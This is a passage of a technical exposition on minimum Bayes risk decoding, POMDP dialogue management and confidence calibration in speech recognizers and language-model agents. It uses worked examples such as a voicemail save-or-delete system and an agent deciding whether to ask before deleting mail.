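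log P(W | A) = log P(W) + (1/12) log P(A | W) − C

where W is the word string, A is the recording and C makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A wrong scale can change which transcript MBR chooses. In the example with ABC, ADX and ADY, multiplying the log-probabilities by three changes the probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to about 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. The order stays the same, but ABC now has an expected 0.92 word errors, which is below the 1.0 for ADC, so MBR chooses ABC. With overconfident scores, almost all the probability goes to the top transcript and MBR repeats the MAP choice.

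Tuning the scale for accuracy does not necessarily recover the true probabilities. When Xu and colleagues tried two scales on the English and Mandarin lattices, dividing by 12 worked better for confusion networks and dividing by 15 for their own MBR method. If the most accurate scale also gave the true probabilities, both methods should have worked better with the same one. Mangu and colleagues also warn that their word probabilities tend to overestimate accuracy because the lattice leaves out some possible transcripts.

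An agent has the same problem if it estimates probabilities by sampling restatements of an instruction. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, can raise the top reading's share from 70% to 95%. The MAP choice would stay the same, but under the inbox losses the change could make an MBR agent stop archiving.

### When MBR and MAP must agree

Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues (2005) proved in *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions* that, for any metric loss, MBR chooses the most probable hypothesis if its probability is above 1/2. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2010), in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, state the condition as a probability of at least 1/2.

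Edit distance is a metric, which means it has three properties. The distance is zero between identical items and positive between different ones. It is the same in both directions (symmetry). Going from one item to another through a third is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).

For the proof, let m be the most probable hypothesis, p its probability and a any other choice. As before, L(a, h) is the loss from choosing a when h is true, and R(a) is the expected loss of a. Since L(m, m) is zero,

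R(a) = p L(a, m) + Σ P(h | x) L(a, h)

R(m) = Σ P(h | x) L(m, h)

where both sums run over every hypothesis except m. Subtracting gives

R(a) − R(m) = p L(a, m) + Σ P(h | x) [L(a, h) − L(m, h)]

The triangle inequality enters here. It guarantees that L(m, h) ≤ L(m, a) + L(a, h), so none of the terms in square brackets can be lower than −L(m, a). The probabilities in the sum add up to 1 − p, and therefore

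R(a) − R(m) ≥ p L(a, m) − (1 − p) L(m, a)

Only now does the proof need symmetry. If L(m, a) equals L(a, m), the right-hand side becomes

R(a) − R(m) ≥ (2p − 1) L(a, m)

This cannot be negative when p is at least 1/2, so no choice has a lower expected loss than m. If p is above 1/2, every other choice is strictly worse. If p is exactly 1/2, another choice may tie with m, for example when two hypotheses each have a probability of 1/2. The proof holds whether or not a is on the list, so it also covers invented strings such as ADC.

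An asymmetric loss escapes the result at the last step. If the triangle inequality still holds, the line before it guarantees agreement only when

p ≥ L(m, a) / [L(m, a) + L(a, m)]

for every alternative a. With equal losses this is the familiar 1/2. If mistaking a for m is 20 times as bad as the reverse, it rises to 20/21, or about 0.952, which is the point at which the inbox agent switched from archiving to deleting when it could not ask.

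Breaking the triangle inequality has a similar effect even if the loss is symmetric. Suppose a quantity is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, and the loss is the squared error. Choosing 0 gives an expected loss of 40. Choosing 4 gives 24, the lowest possible, although 4 is certain to be wrong. Squared error breaks the triangle inequality because one error of 10 counts as 100, while two errors of 5 count as 50. If the loss is the absolute error, which is a metric, the best choice is 0.

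The theorem also helps explain why ordinary speech recognition doesn't use clarifying questions. We can treat a question as another point in the space, at a distance c from every reading. If the loss is a metric, the triangle inequality means that any two readings are at most 2c apart, so no mistake is worse than asking two questions. The agent then never gains by asking once a reading has a probability of at least 1/2. But if an agent can destroy data, one mistake may be as bad as hundreds of questions, and no metric can represent both losses.

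Edit distance gives whole numbers, which extends the guarantee to some cases in which p is below 1/2. Consider a hypothesis h that is one word away from m. Any choice other than h itself is at least one word away from h, so it cannot do better than m if h is true. Such hypotheses can drop out of the worst case, apart from the one that might itself be the alternative choice. Schlüter and colleagues therefore show that MAP and MBR agree whenever

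2p + S − M ≥ 1

where S is the total probability of the hypotheses one word away from m, and M is the largest single probability among them. They also give a simple test. If the expected number of word errors in the MAP transcript is at most 1/2, then p must be at least 1/2, because every wrong transcript contains at least one error.

### How often the decisions differ

In the 2010 paper, Schlüter and colleagues checked these results on three test sets, using lists of 10,000 transcripts. They compared MAP with two approximations to MBR, one that chose a transcript from the list and one that could build new transcripts. The table shows how often the three methods disagreed on a segment of speech, and the word error rates for MAP and the list version of MBR.

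| Test set | Average segment | Decisions differ | Word error, MAP | Word error, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 16.4 words | 4.2% | 3.95% | 3.78% |
| European Parliament, Spanish | 37.2 words | 20.6% | 9.63% | 9.49% |
| European Parliament, English | 39.1 words | 26.6% | 9.77% | 9.67% |

The conditions guaranteed that the methods would agree on about 82% of the Wall Street Journal segments, 34% of the Spanish ones and 20% of the English ones. In practice, the methods agreed much more often. They differed on about 31 of the 740 Wall Street Journal segments, and on those MBR reduced the word error rate from 16.6% to 13.2%. These hard segments were too few to change the overall error rate much.

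From the simple test, Schlüter and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that MBR should have a considerable effect on segments of M words only when the word error rate is above roughly 1/(2M). This threshold is about 3% for Wall Street Journal segments, close to the actual error rate, and 10% for a five-word voice command. A good recognizer would therefore rarely change its transcript of a short command by counting expected word errors. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) generalizes the conditions to any whole-number metric, with no assumptions about the probability distributions. Its simulations support the pattern, with large gains depending on high initial error rates.

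Xu and colleagues also found larger gains where error rates were higher. They reduced the word error rate of six English news systems by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points; with MAP decoding, those systems had error rates of about 25% to 28%. On three Arabic systems with error rates near 13%, confusion networks gave no improvement, and Xu and colleagues' own method made two of the systems slightly worse.

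In their Mandarin experiments, MBR helped only when its loss matched the evaluation metric. That metric was character errors, because Mandarin text has no fixed boundaries between words. MBR beat MAP on all six systems when it minimized expected character errors, but did worse than MAP on all six when it minimized expected word errors. In one system, the character error rate was 17.95% for MAP, 17.70% for MBR with the character loss and 18.11% for MBR with the word loss. The mismatch had this effect even though word and character errors are closely related, so MBR could also do worse than MAP when a designer uses a rough substitute for the real harm of an agent's mistakes.

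### A loss learned from the recognizer's mistakes

Ordinary edit distance treats all substitutions alike. *Task-Specific Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding using Learned Edit Distance* (Shafran and Byrne, 2004) gives an example in which a recognizer assigns equal probability to "Look who's here", "Book is here" and "Yeah right here". Each differs from the others by two words, so MBR does not favor any of them. If past transcripts show that the recognizer often turns "look" into "book" and shortens "who's" to "is", the first candidate is the better choice.

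Shafran and Byrne learned these patterns from 84 hours of Czech testimony. They ran the recognizer on its own training recordings, after rebuilding the language model without the transcripts of the recordings being recognized. They then aligned the output with the correct transcripts to count how often the recognizer confused each pair of words. From these counts they estimated about 19,000 separate penalties, with low penalties for frequent confusions and fixed high penalties for pairs with too little data.

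The test set contained about two hours of speech from ten new speakers. Using lists of 200 transcripts, the word error rate was 45.4% for MAP, 45.0% for MBR with ordinary edit distance and 44.4% for MBR with the learned loss. With lists of only 50, the learned loss gave 44.5%. Ordinary MBR chose a different transcript from MAP on about 33% of utterances, and MBR with the learned loss did so on about 61%. The learned version can differ from MAP this often partly because its loss is not a metric. The penalty for replacing one word with another can differ from the penalty for the reverse, and a few penalties are negative, where the recognizer got a word wrong more often than right.

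The learned numbers reflect how often the recognizer makes a mistake but not how much the mistake matters, so the loss works largely as a correction to the recognizer's probabilities. This could be dangerous for an agent, because a recognizer that often confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" would learn a low loss for that pair, however much harm the mistake could do. Confusion data can help an agent estimate what the user said, but estimates of the harm from acting on a mistake have to come from another source.

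### A re-test on Whisper

The early gains came from recognizers with separate acoustic and language models. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, repeated the comparison mainly on Whisper, OpenAI's family of neural speech recognizers, which produce the transcript directly from the audio. Jinnai sampled up to 64 transcripts per utterance and chose the one most similar to the rest, as measured by BLEU, a translation metric that counts shared words and short runs of words. Jinnai did not use word error as the loss because MBR tends to inflate whatever score it optimizes, which could have exaggerated the improvement.

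On clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English, the word error rate of the large-v3 model fell from 0.036 with beam search to 0.029 with MBR, a relative reduction of about 19%. The lattice method's relative reduction on Switchboard was 3%. Four samples were enough for MBR to reach 0.031 on LibriSpeech. When Jinnai added background noise as loud as the speech, MBR reduced the rate from 0.081 to 0.057 on LibriSpeech and from 0.117 to 0.098 on VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speech.

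The size of the gain on clean speech is surprising, given the theorem. Jinnai describes Whisper's probabilities as highly peaked, and by the theorem MBR and MAP choose the same transcript whenever the loss is a metric and one transcript has at least half the probability. The improvement could come from utterances where no transcript reaches half. It could also come from beam search failing to find the most probable transcript, or from the similarity measure, since Jinnai notes that such measures are often asymmetric and may break the triangle inequality. The choice of measure seems to matter little on clean speech. On 1,000 clean utterances, the word error rate was 0.042 with beam search, 0.033 using MBR with BLEU, and 0.034 or 0.035 using MBR with two neural measures.

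Using an oracle to pick the best of the 64 samples for each of those utterances would have lowered the word error rate to 0.013, so MBR often did not select the best transcript among the samples. Jinnai also points out that MBR cannot correct a bias that most of the model's outputs share.

The exception was AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. With added noise, the word error rate was 0.380 using beam search and 0.568 using MBR. Noise alone does not explain this, because MBR beat beam search on LibriSpeech at every noise level Jinnai tried, including some much louder than the speech. Jinnai found that MBR did worse mainly on utterances of fewer than six words. AMI contains many of these, often fillers such as "yeah" or "hmm".

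Jinnai suggests after the fact that the likely cause is BLEU, which is uninformative on such short strings. The samples "yeah" and "yes", for example, share no words, so their similarity is zero. When nearly all the comparisons give zero, every candidate has about the same score and the choice is close to arbitrary. BLEU also looks for matching runs of two to four words, which a one-word answer cannot contain, and this makes the problem worse. The comparison of similarity measures used LibriSpeech, so it cannot show whether a different measure would have improved the AMI result. The possibility matters for voice agents because the answer to a clarifying question is often a single word.

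## A voicemail assistant that must save, delete or ask

A program can mishear the answer to a clarifying question and may have to ask again. In the inbox example, one answer settled what the user meant, so the program only had to compare the loss from asking with the loss from acting. When answers are unreliable, a question's value also depends on what the program does next.

Williams and Young (2007) illustrate this in *Partially observable Markov decision processes for spoken dialog systems*. A caller has listened to a voicemail message and wants a telephone system either to save it or to delete it. Before the system asks anything, the probability that the caller wants to save the message is 0.65. If the caller says "save", the speech recognizer reports "delete" with probability 0.2. If the caller says "delete", it reports "save" with probability 0.3. The example uses rewards, which the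 system tries to maximize, in place of losses:

| Action | Caller wants to save | Caller wants to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Save | +5 | −10 |
| Delete | −20 | +5 |
| Ask | −1 | −1 |

One of the paper's figures ends with a reward of +10 for the correct action. This is probably an error, since the paper's table gives +5.

### Keeping track of what the caller wants

Williams and Young treat the call as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process models a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the program takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the program cannot see the state directly. It receives observations that may be misleading and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. A policy specifies an action for every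 belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Many POMDPs give later rewards less weight, but a call this short can be analysed without this discounting.

In the voicemail example, the states are the two things the caller may want, and an observation is the word that the recognizer reports. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of that observation in that state, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the caller wants to save the message but the recognizer reports "delete". The probability of "save" falls from 0.65 to

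(0.65 × 0.2) / (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.7) = 0.347

If the program asks again and the recognizer reports "save", the probability rises to 0.586. A second "save" raises it to about 0.79. If the program then saves the message, the total reward is 2, from three questions at −1 each plus a correct save at +5. A program that acted on the first answer alone would have deleted a message the caller wanted.

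A POMDP can also allow for a state that changes during the conversation, for example if the caller has second thoughts. The general update is

b′(s′) = k P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where b is the old belief, b′ the new one, a the action, o the observation and k the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum works out how probable each new state s′ was before the observation arrived. In the voicemail example, asking a question does not change what the caller wants, so the sum is simply the old probability.

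### Why a second question can justify the first

If the program acts at once, saving has an expected reward of 0.65 × 5 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.25. Deleting has an expected reward of −0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 5 = −11.25. Saving is therefore the better immediate action.

Now suppose the program asks once and then does what the recognizer reports. With probability 0.625 the report is "save", which raises the probability that the caller wants to save to 0.832, and saving is then worth 2.48. With probability 0.375 the report is "delete". Deleting is then worth −3.67, which is bad but still better than saving at −4.80. The expected reward, including the question, is

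0.625 × 2.48 + 0.375 × (−3.67) − 1 = −0.825

This is worse than saving at once. The value of information is the gain in expected reward from acting after an answer instead of before it, not counting the penalty for asking. An answer certain to be right would be worth 5.25 here, because it would raise the expected reward from −0.25 to 5. Because the recognizer makes errors, its answer is worth only 0.425, which is less than the penalty for asking.

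A better plan is to save if the first report is "save" but ask again if it is "delete", then follow the second report. Its expected reward is about +0.30. The second question makes the first worthwhile because it reduces wrong deletions, the most harmful mistake. With one question, the program wrongly deletes the message in 13% of calls. With the two-question plan, it does so only if the recognizer mishears "save" twice, which happens in 2.6% of calls. Wrong saves rise from 10.5% to about 18%, but each does half as much harm as a wrong deletion, and the program asks only 1.375 questions per call on average.

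A rule that looks only one step ahead misses this plan. It never asks, because the expected reward is −0.25 for saving now and −0.825 for asking once and then acting. Allowing a third question when the first two reports disagree adds less, raising the expected reward to about 0.37.

These figures assume that the recognizer's mistakes are independent. A strong accent or a bad line could make it mishear the same word every time. If the second report always repeats the first, the second question adds no information and the two-question plan is worth −1.2.

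The result also depends on a fairly high error rate. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that a commercial AT&T system recognized 92.1% of answers to yes/no questions correctly. Most failures came from callers who said something outside the set of phrases the recognizer could handle. If both error rates in the voicemail example were 8%, a single question would be worth asking even without a second check, with an expected reward of 2.28. Checking again before a deletion would raise the reward to 2.72.

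### Why the program deletes less readily than it saves

A wrong deletion has a loss of 20 and a wrong save has a loss of 10, so the program should require stronger evidence to delete than to save. The table gives the best first action for each probability that the caller wants to save the message and each limit on how many questions the program may ask.

| Questions allowed | Delete | Ask | Save |
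|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.375 | not possible | above 0.375 |
| One | below 0.224 | 0.224 to 0.613 | above 0.613 |
| Two | below 0.157 | 0.157 to 0.720 | above 0.720 |

The range for deleting is smaller than the range for saving in every row. Without asking, the program should delete only if it is at least 62.5% sure that the caller wants the message deleted, but it needs to be only 37.5% sure to save. If both mistakes had a loss of 10, the threshold would be 50% for each action.

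Both ranges shrink when the program can ask more questions. The starting probability of 0.65 is just inside the range for saving if the program can ask one question, but inside the range for asking if it can ask two. The right threshold for acting therefore depends on what the program can do later as well as on the harm from a mistake.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's LookOut, the assistant that offered to schedule meetings, also chose by expected utility but did not plan a series of questions. Acting, asking and doing nothing each had one utility if the user wanted the service and another if the user did not.

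Paek and Horvitz (2000) extended this approach to spoken conversation in *Conversation as Action under Uncertainty*. Their systems handled uncertainty about whether a person was addressing them, which words the person had said or what the person wanted. They used expected utility to choose between going ahead and trying to clear it up.

Williams describes choosing by immediate utility as a POMDP with a discount factor of zero, so later rewards are ignored. This avoids the difficulty of planning, but the designer has to choose a utility for asking a question that accounts for its later effects, which can take more trial and error.

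In the voicemail example, such a utility has to account for the recognizer's error rates and the program's later choices. The two-question plan has an expected reward of 2.8 if the caller wants to save and −4.35 if the caller wants to delete. A designer who entered these as the two utilities of asking would get the right first decision from a one-step rule, since 0.65 × 2.8 − 0.35 × 4.35 is again about 0.30. But a user could not supply these numbers just by saying how annoying questions are, and they would change with each new recognizer. With a POMDP, the designer specifies the penalty for a question and the solver calculates the rest.

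### Results from a simulated ticket service

Williams and Young tested the approach on a larger simulated task, in which a caller buys a ticket between two of three cities. The system can ask for a city, confirm one, issue a ticket or give up. The right ticket earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, giving up loses 5 and most other steps lose 1. The system must track the caller's itinerary and most recent statement and the history of the conversation, which together give 1,945 possible states.

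In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, Williams, Poupart and Young compared a POMDP policy on this task with a more conventional one. The POMDP policy kept probabilities for all the possibilities. The conventional policy kept a single best guess about what the caller had said and used a threshold to sort the recognizer's confidence scores, which estimate how likely each result is to be correct, into high and low. When the recognizer was wrong half the time and its confidence scores carried no information, the POMDP policy averaged 0.7 points per conversation and the conventional policy −3.1. Very informative scores raised the POMDP policy's average to 3.2. The POMDP policy did better than the conventional one at every error rate tested, from 0% to 65%.

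An earlier technical report, *Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations* (Williams, Poupart and Young, 2005), compared a POMDP policy with three hand-written ones. Two of these asked for each city and issued the ticket without confirming anything, and differed in whether they gave up after a nonsensical answer. The third confirmed every city. The POMDP policy beat all three at every error rate. Its largest lead was about 1.2 points over one of the policies without confirmation, 2.5 over the other and 5 over the policy that always confirmed. Confirming every city was the worst of the four approaches even when the recognizer made many mistakes, so extra questions by themselves are not a good defence against error.

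Williams and colleagues then ran the hand-written policies with a program that tracked the probability of each possible caller goal. At each turn, it jumped to the step of the hand-written plan with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. When confidence scores were very informative, all three policies did about as well as the POMDP policy. In those conditions, searching for an entirely new plan added little beyond using the probabilities to choose among hand-written steps. This is encouraging for agents because a developer could add probabilities to an existing set of actions without optimizing a complete policy.

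The simulated callers behaved exactly as the POMDP assumed, which favours it. Policies tuned for one recognition error rate did not fail badly at another, so a moderate mistake about that rate seems tolerable. A wrong model of the caller may be more serious. Williams's 2010 review cites studies in which systems tuned on overly simple simulated users did well with those users but very poorly with more realistic ones. It also cites experiments with paid participants in which POMDP systems completed more conversations successfully than hand-designed ones, so the advantage is not confined to simulations.

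### Too many states, and rewards set by trial and error

The calculations grow very quickly. Williams considers a service that needs four details from the caller, each with 1,000 possible values. There are 10¹² possible goals, and updating the belief directly after one answer would take on the order of 10⁴⁸ steps.

Grouping the goals makes the update manageable. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues start with all goals in one group and split it only when the conversation gives a reason to. In their tourist information system, a request for a bar splits the group of all venues into bars, with 40% of its probability, and everything else, with 60%. When choosing an action, the system considers only the one or two most probable goals. It also reserves some probability for the possibility that what the caller said is missing from the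 recognizer's list.

Even so, training took around 100,000 conversations, so Young and colleagues had to use simulated callers. The grouping also relies on the caller's goal staying the same throughout. A later review, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013), still described exact optimization as intractable. An agent choosing among three readings of one instruction could easily update its belief, but planning becomes harder once its actions can also change the files or accounts it is working on.

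An optimizer can also find behaviour that earns a high reward but makes no sense to a user. In an early trial of the ticket service, the policy asked callers to confirm a city before they had named one. This worked because the recognizer was more accurate on answers to confirmation questions, and with only three cities the program could find the right one by elimination. After Williams and colleagues added a penalty of 3 points for confirming a city too early, the new policies sometimes asked for the same city several times instead of confirming it.

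Five years later, Williams wrote that the choice of rewards was still poorly understood and that developers tried different values until the policy looked reasonable. This weakens the claim that the rewards express what users want, because rewards chosen this way largely reflect the developer's judgment of the system's behaviour. Williams suggests inferring the rewards from existing hand-designed systems, by finding values that would make their decisions optimal. But this would also copy any poor judgments in those systems.

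### Guaranteed rules around an optimized choice

Companies also need to guarantee some behaviour. A bank may require its telephone system to verify a password before every transfer, and a large penalty for skipping the check lowers the expected reward of a violation but doesn't rule it out. *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (Williams, 2008) proposes running a hand-written controller alongside the POMDP. At each turn, the controller lists the actions that the rules allow. The POMDP chooses the action on that list with the highest expected reward, so it can't choose a forbidden one, whatever the probabilities are.

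Williams built this into a telephone service at AT&T that connected callers to any of 50,000 employees by name. The controller allowed the system to transfer a call only after it had tried to confirm the name, and to ask for a city only if several employees shared the name. A correct transfer earned 20 points, a wrong one lost 20 and each step lost 1. Williams used transcripts of 320 real calls to model the callers and the recognizer, then trained policies on between 10 and 10,000 simulated calls.

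In simulation, with enough training, the restricted POMDP completed about the same share of calls as one that could take any action at any time, and both did better than the original hand-written system. The restricted version needed far fewer training calls to reach that level, and its results varied less between repeated runs. AT&T Labs installed one of the restricted policies on its internal phone system, alongside the original.

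The same design would suit the voicemail system. A rule could allow deletion only after the recognizer has reported "delete" twice. This would not change the two-question plan, which never deletes on less evidence. But if the developer had underestimated the recognizer's error rate, an optimizer without the rule might delete after a single report, and the rule would prevent that.

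## Business search by voice: how likely each hypothesis is, and whether the right one is listed

The voicemail program had to distinguish only two intentions, and it had a table of how often the recognizer confused them. A telephone directory service has no such table. A caller may name any of a great many businesses, and the right one may be missing from the recognizer's list. An agent interpreting a free-form instruction has a similar problem. To compute an expected loss, it needs a probability for each reading on its list and another for the possibility that the user meant something else.

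Williams and Balakrishnan (2009), in *Estimating probability of correctness for ASR N-Best lists*, estimated how likely each transcript in a speech recognizer's N-best list was to be correct, and how likely the correct one was to be missing, for business searches at AT&T. They added a "not listed" entry to each list, so N transcripts needed N + 1 probabilities. They kept the recognizer's ranking and tried only to assign calibrated probabilities to it.

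### A three-way classifier and a curve

Williams and Balakrishnan trained a three-class classifier to predict whether the correct transcript was the first entry in the list, a later entry or not listed. A class for each position would have been simpler, but lists vary in length, and each lower position holds the correct transcript in only a few examples. The classifier's inputs were five measurements of the recognizer's output, including the length of the list, the probability of the best path through the confusion network and how well that path fitted the sound.

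A Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, then divides the "later entry" probability among the individual entries. It uses relative position, because the correct entry was about as likely to be in the top half of a list with more than 100 entries as in the top half of a shorter one. For entry n, where n is at least 2,

P(entry n) = P(later entry) × [F((n − 1)/(N − 1)) − F((n − 2)/(N − 1))]

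where F(x) is the share of the curve's area below x. Suppose the classifier gives 0.60 to the first of five entries, 0.15 to the later ones and 0.25 to "not listed". With a Beta distribution whose two parameters are 1 and 2, entries two to five get about 0.066, 0.047, 0.028 and 0.009.

### Where the improvement came from

The utterances came from real users looking for a business. One corpus had 2,000 high-quality recordings from Speak4It, a mobile search application. The other two came from 14,000 calls to AT&T's directory service and contained callers' answers to questions about the city and state and about the business. The baseline took its probabilities from the confusion network, which assigns no probability to the right hypothesis being unlisted. To allow a comparison, Williams and Balakrishnan gave that case a fixed probability of 0.284, estimated from the training data, and multiplied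 the network's probabilities by 0.716.

The table shows the mean log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a method assigned to the correct outcome. Values closer to zero are better. The classifier in the table is a logistic regression. A version based on support vector machines did about as well.

| Corpus | Listed only, baseline | Listed only, regression | All utterances, baseline | All utterances, regression |
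|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak4It | −0.714 | −0.703 | −1.12 | −0.890 |
| City and state | −0.251 | −0.222 | −0.821 | −0.734 |
| Business name | −0.636 | −0.581 | −1.00 | −0.824 |

Across all utterances, the regression was significantly better than the baseline on every corpus. On Speak4It, the geometric mean probability of the correct outcome rose from about 33% to 41%. When the correct transcript was on the list, the two methods did not differ significantly on any corpus. The regression therefore helped mostly by better estimating whether the list contained the correct transcript, and hardly at all by better dividing probability among the entries.

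Part of that benefit may have come simply from matching each corpus's own rate of missing transcripts. When the correct transcript is missing, the baseline always scores the logarithm of 0.284, or −1.26. Combined with the averages in the table, this implies that the transcript was missing for about a third of the utterances in Speak4It and cities, but only about a tenth in business names. Replacing 0.284 with each corpus's own rate would have closed about 3% of the gap between baseline and regression on Speak4It, about 12% on cities, and roughly half on business names. An agent's developer could likewise start by recording, for each type of request, how often users meant something unlisted.

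Williams and Balakrishnan plotted calibration only for the first entry on Speak4It, where the regression was fairly accurate. The regression was also better for deciding whether to accept that entry than any one of its input measurements. They did not test whether a complete dialogue system made fewer mistakes with these probabilities. They also worked with words, and left to future work the probabilities of concepts, which would be closer to an agent's readings.

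### What the errors do to the inbox decision

In the inbox example, an agent that gave probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to deleting, archiving and unsubscribing chose to delete, with an expected loss of 3 against 4 for asking. Suppose now that the three readings together hold only 95% of the probability, and that deletion is wrong under every reading that is not listed. The true probability that the user wants deletion is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, and the expected loss of deleting is 7.85. The agent should ask. If the unlisted readings have a total probability m, the expected loss of deleting is

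3(1 − m) + 100m

which is below 4 only if m is below about 1%. A list that covers 95% of what users mean sounds good, but it is not good enough for this decision.

The question also has to let the user give an interpretation the agent didn't list. If the agent offers only deleting, archiving and unsubscribing, a user who wanted the mail sorted into folders may pick the closest option. The loss of 4 for asking assumes that the user can answer "none of these".

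Miscalibration can cause larger losses. If the list is complete but readings with a reported probability of 0.97 are right only 85% of the time, deleting has an expected loss of 15. If instead readings reported at 0.90 are right 99.9% of the time, the agent asks a needless question at a loss of 4, when deleting would have had an expected loss of 0.1. Underconfidence can add at most 5 to this agent's loss per request, the loss from archiving mail that the user wanted gone, while overconfidence can add up to 100.

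The agent cannot detect either problem from its own calculation. A model's true risk is the average distance between its answers and the right one. Tomov and colleagues prove that, when there is one right answer, the risk a model computes for its best choice is a lower bound on its true risk. A high computed risk is therefore a reliable warning, but the true risk can still be high when the computed risk is low, because a model that puts all its probability on the wrong reading computes a risk of zero.

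### Three sources of probability in a language model

A program can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer, by sampling many answers and counting how often each meaning occurs, or by asking the model to state a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other.

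The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. A model that reports 0.85 for every reading is perfectly calibrated if 85% of them are right, but its scores don't help the agent tell right readings from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores.

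In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared token confidence with stated confidence for the same answers from five open models on four sets of questions. They measured token probabilities in several contexts, including after the question alone and after the prompt that had produced the answer.

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
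| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have nearly the same average calibration error but err in opposite directions. The score read after the bare question averaged 0.149 and was usually too low, while the score read after the original prompt averaged 0.732 and was too high in all 20 combinations of model and question set. An agent with a deletion threshold of 0.96 could therefore delete or hold back depending on which score its developer used. Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, and the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

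The user's language can also affect calibration. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. Small models' stated confidence may carry almost no information. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

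Sampling frequencies have the strongest supporting evidence, but not for the models people use as agents, which normally have instruction training and reason before they act. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered directly, even at the smallest sizes. Instruction training could break this calibration, and so could reasoning step by step before answering, which made base models underconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 changed its answers more than the base version when researchers paraphrased the question.

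Like a confusion network, a set of samples leaves no probability for "not listed". The Good–Turing method can supply an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that it estimates the chance that the next draw will be new as the share of draws so far that have occurred exactly once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to samples from language models. If an agent samples 50 restatements of "clean up my inbox" and two readings turn up once each, the estimated chance of a new reading is 2/50, or 4%. With 50 samples, the estimate moves in steps of 2%, which is too coarse to show whether the missing probability is below the 1% that deletion requires. The estimate also depends on the grouping, since paraphrases that the program fails to merge look like new readings. It covers only what the model would say next, so it does not account for a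 reading that the user has in mind but the model never produces.

Agents can also be overconfident about whether they will complete a whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict their own success, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Prompts that told the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows that good calibration at each step does not ensure good calibration over the whole task. If each of two steps is right 90% of the time, both are right in 80% to 90% of runs, depending on how often the errors occur together. In its tests on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

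### Confident answers to ambiguous requests

Most of these studies measure whether a model answers clear questions correctly, not whether it understands what the user wants.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the two by writing 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer without asking what the question meant. The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. They rated how well each score identified the responses to reject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

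| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings among samples | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Having several valid answers made the models look too uncertain, because their samples were spread across those answers. Ambiguity made them look too certain. They almost never asked for clarification and instead consistently answered one interpretation, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering, showed the same decline in performance.

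This is a problem for an agent that simply counts its samples. If it draws 50 plans for "clean up my inbox" and all 50 delete old mail, that may show only that the model always makes the same assumption. Having the model list possible readings before planning would be better, though it may still miss some. A separate signal for ambiguity also helps. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding the output of an ambiguity classifier improved predictions of a model's errors across models, datasets and uncertainty scores. The classifier's probabilities often worked as well as human labels or better, perhaps because the probabilities are graded and the labels are binary.

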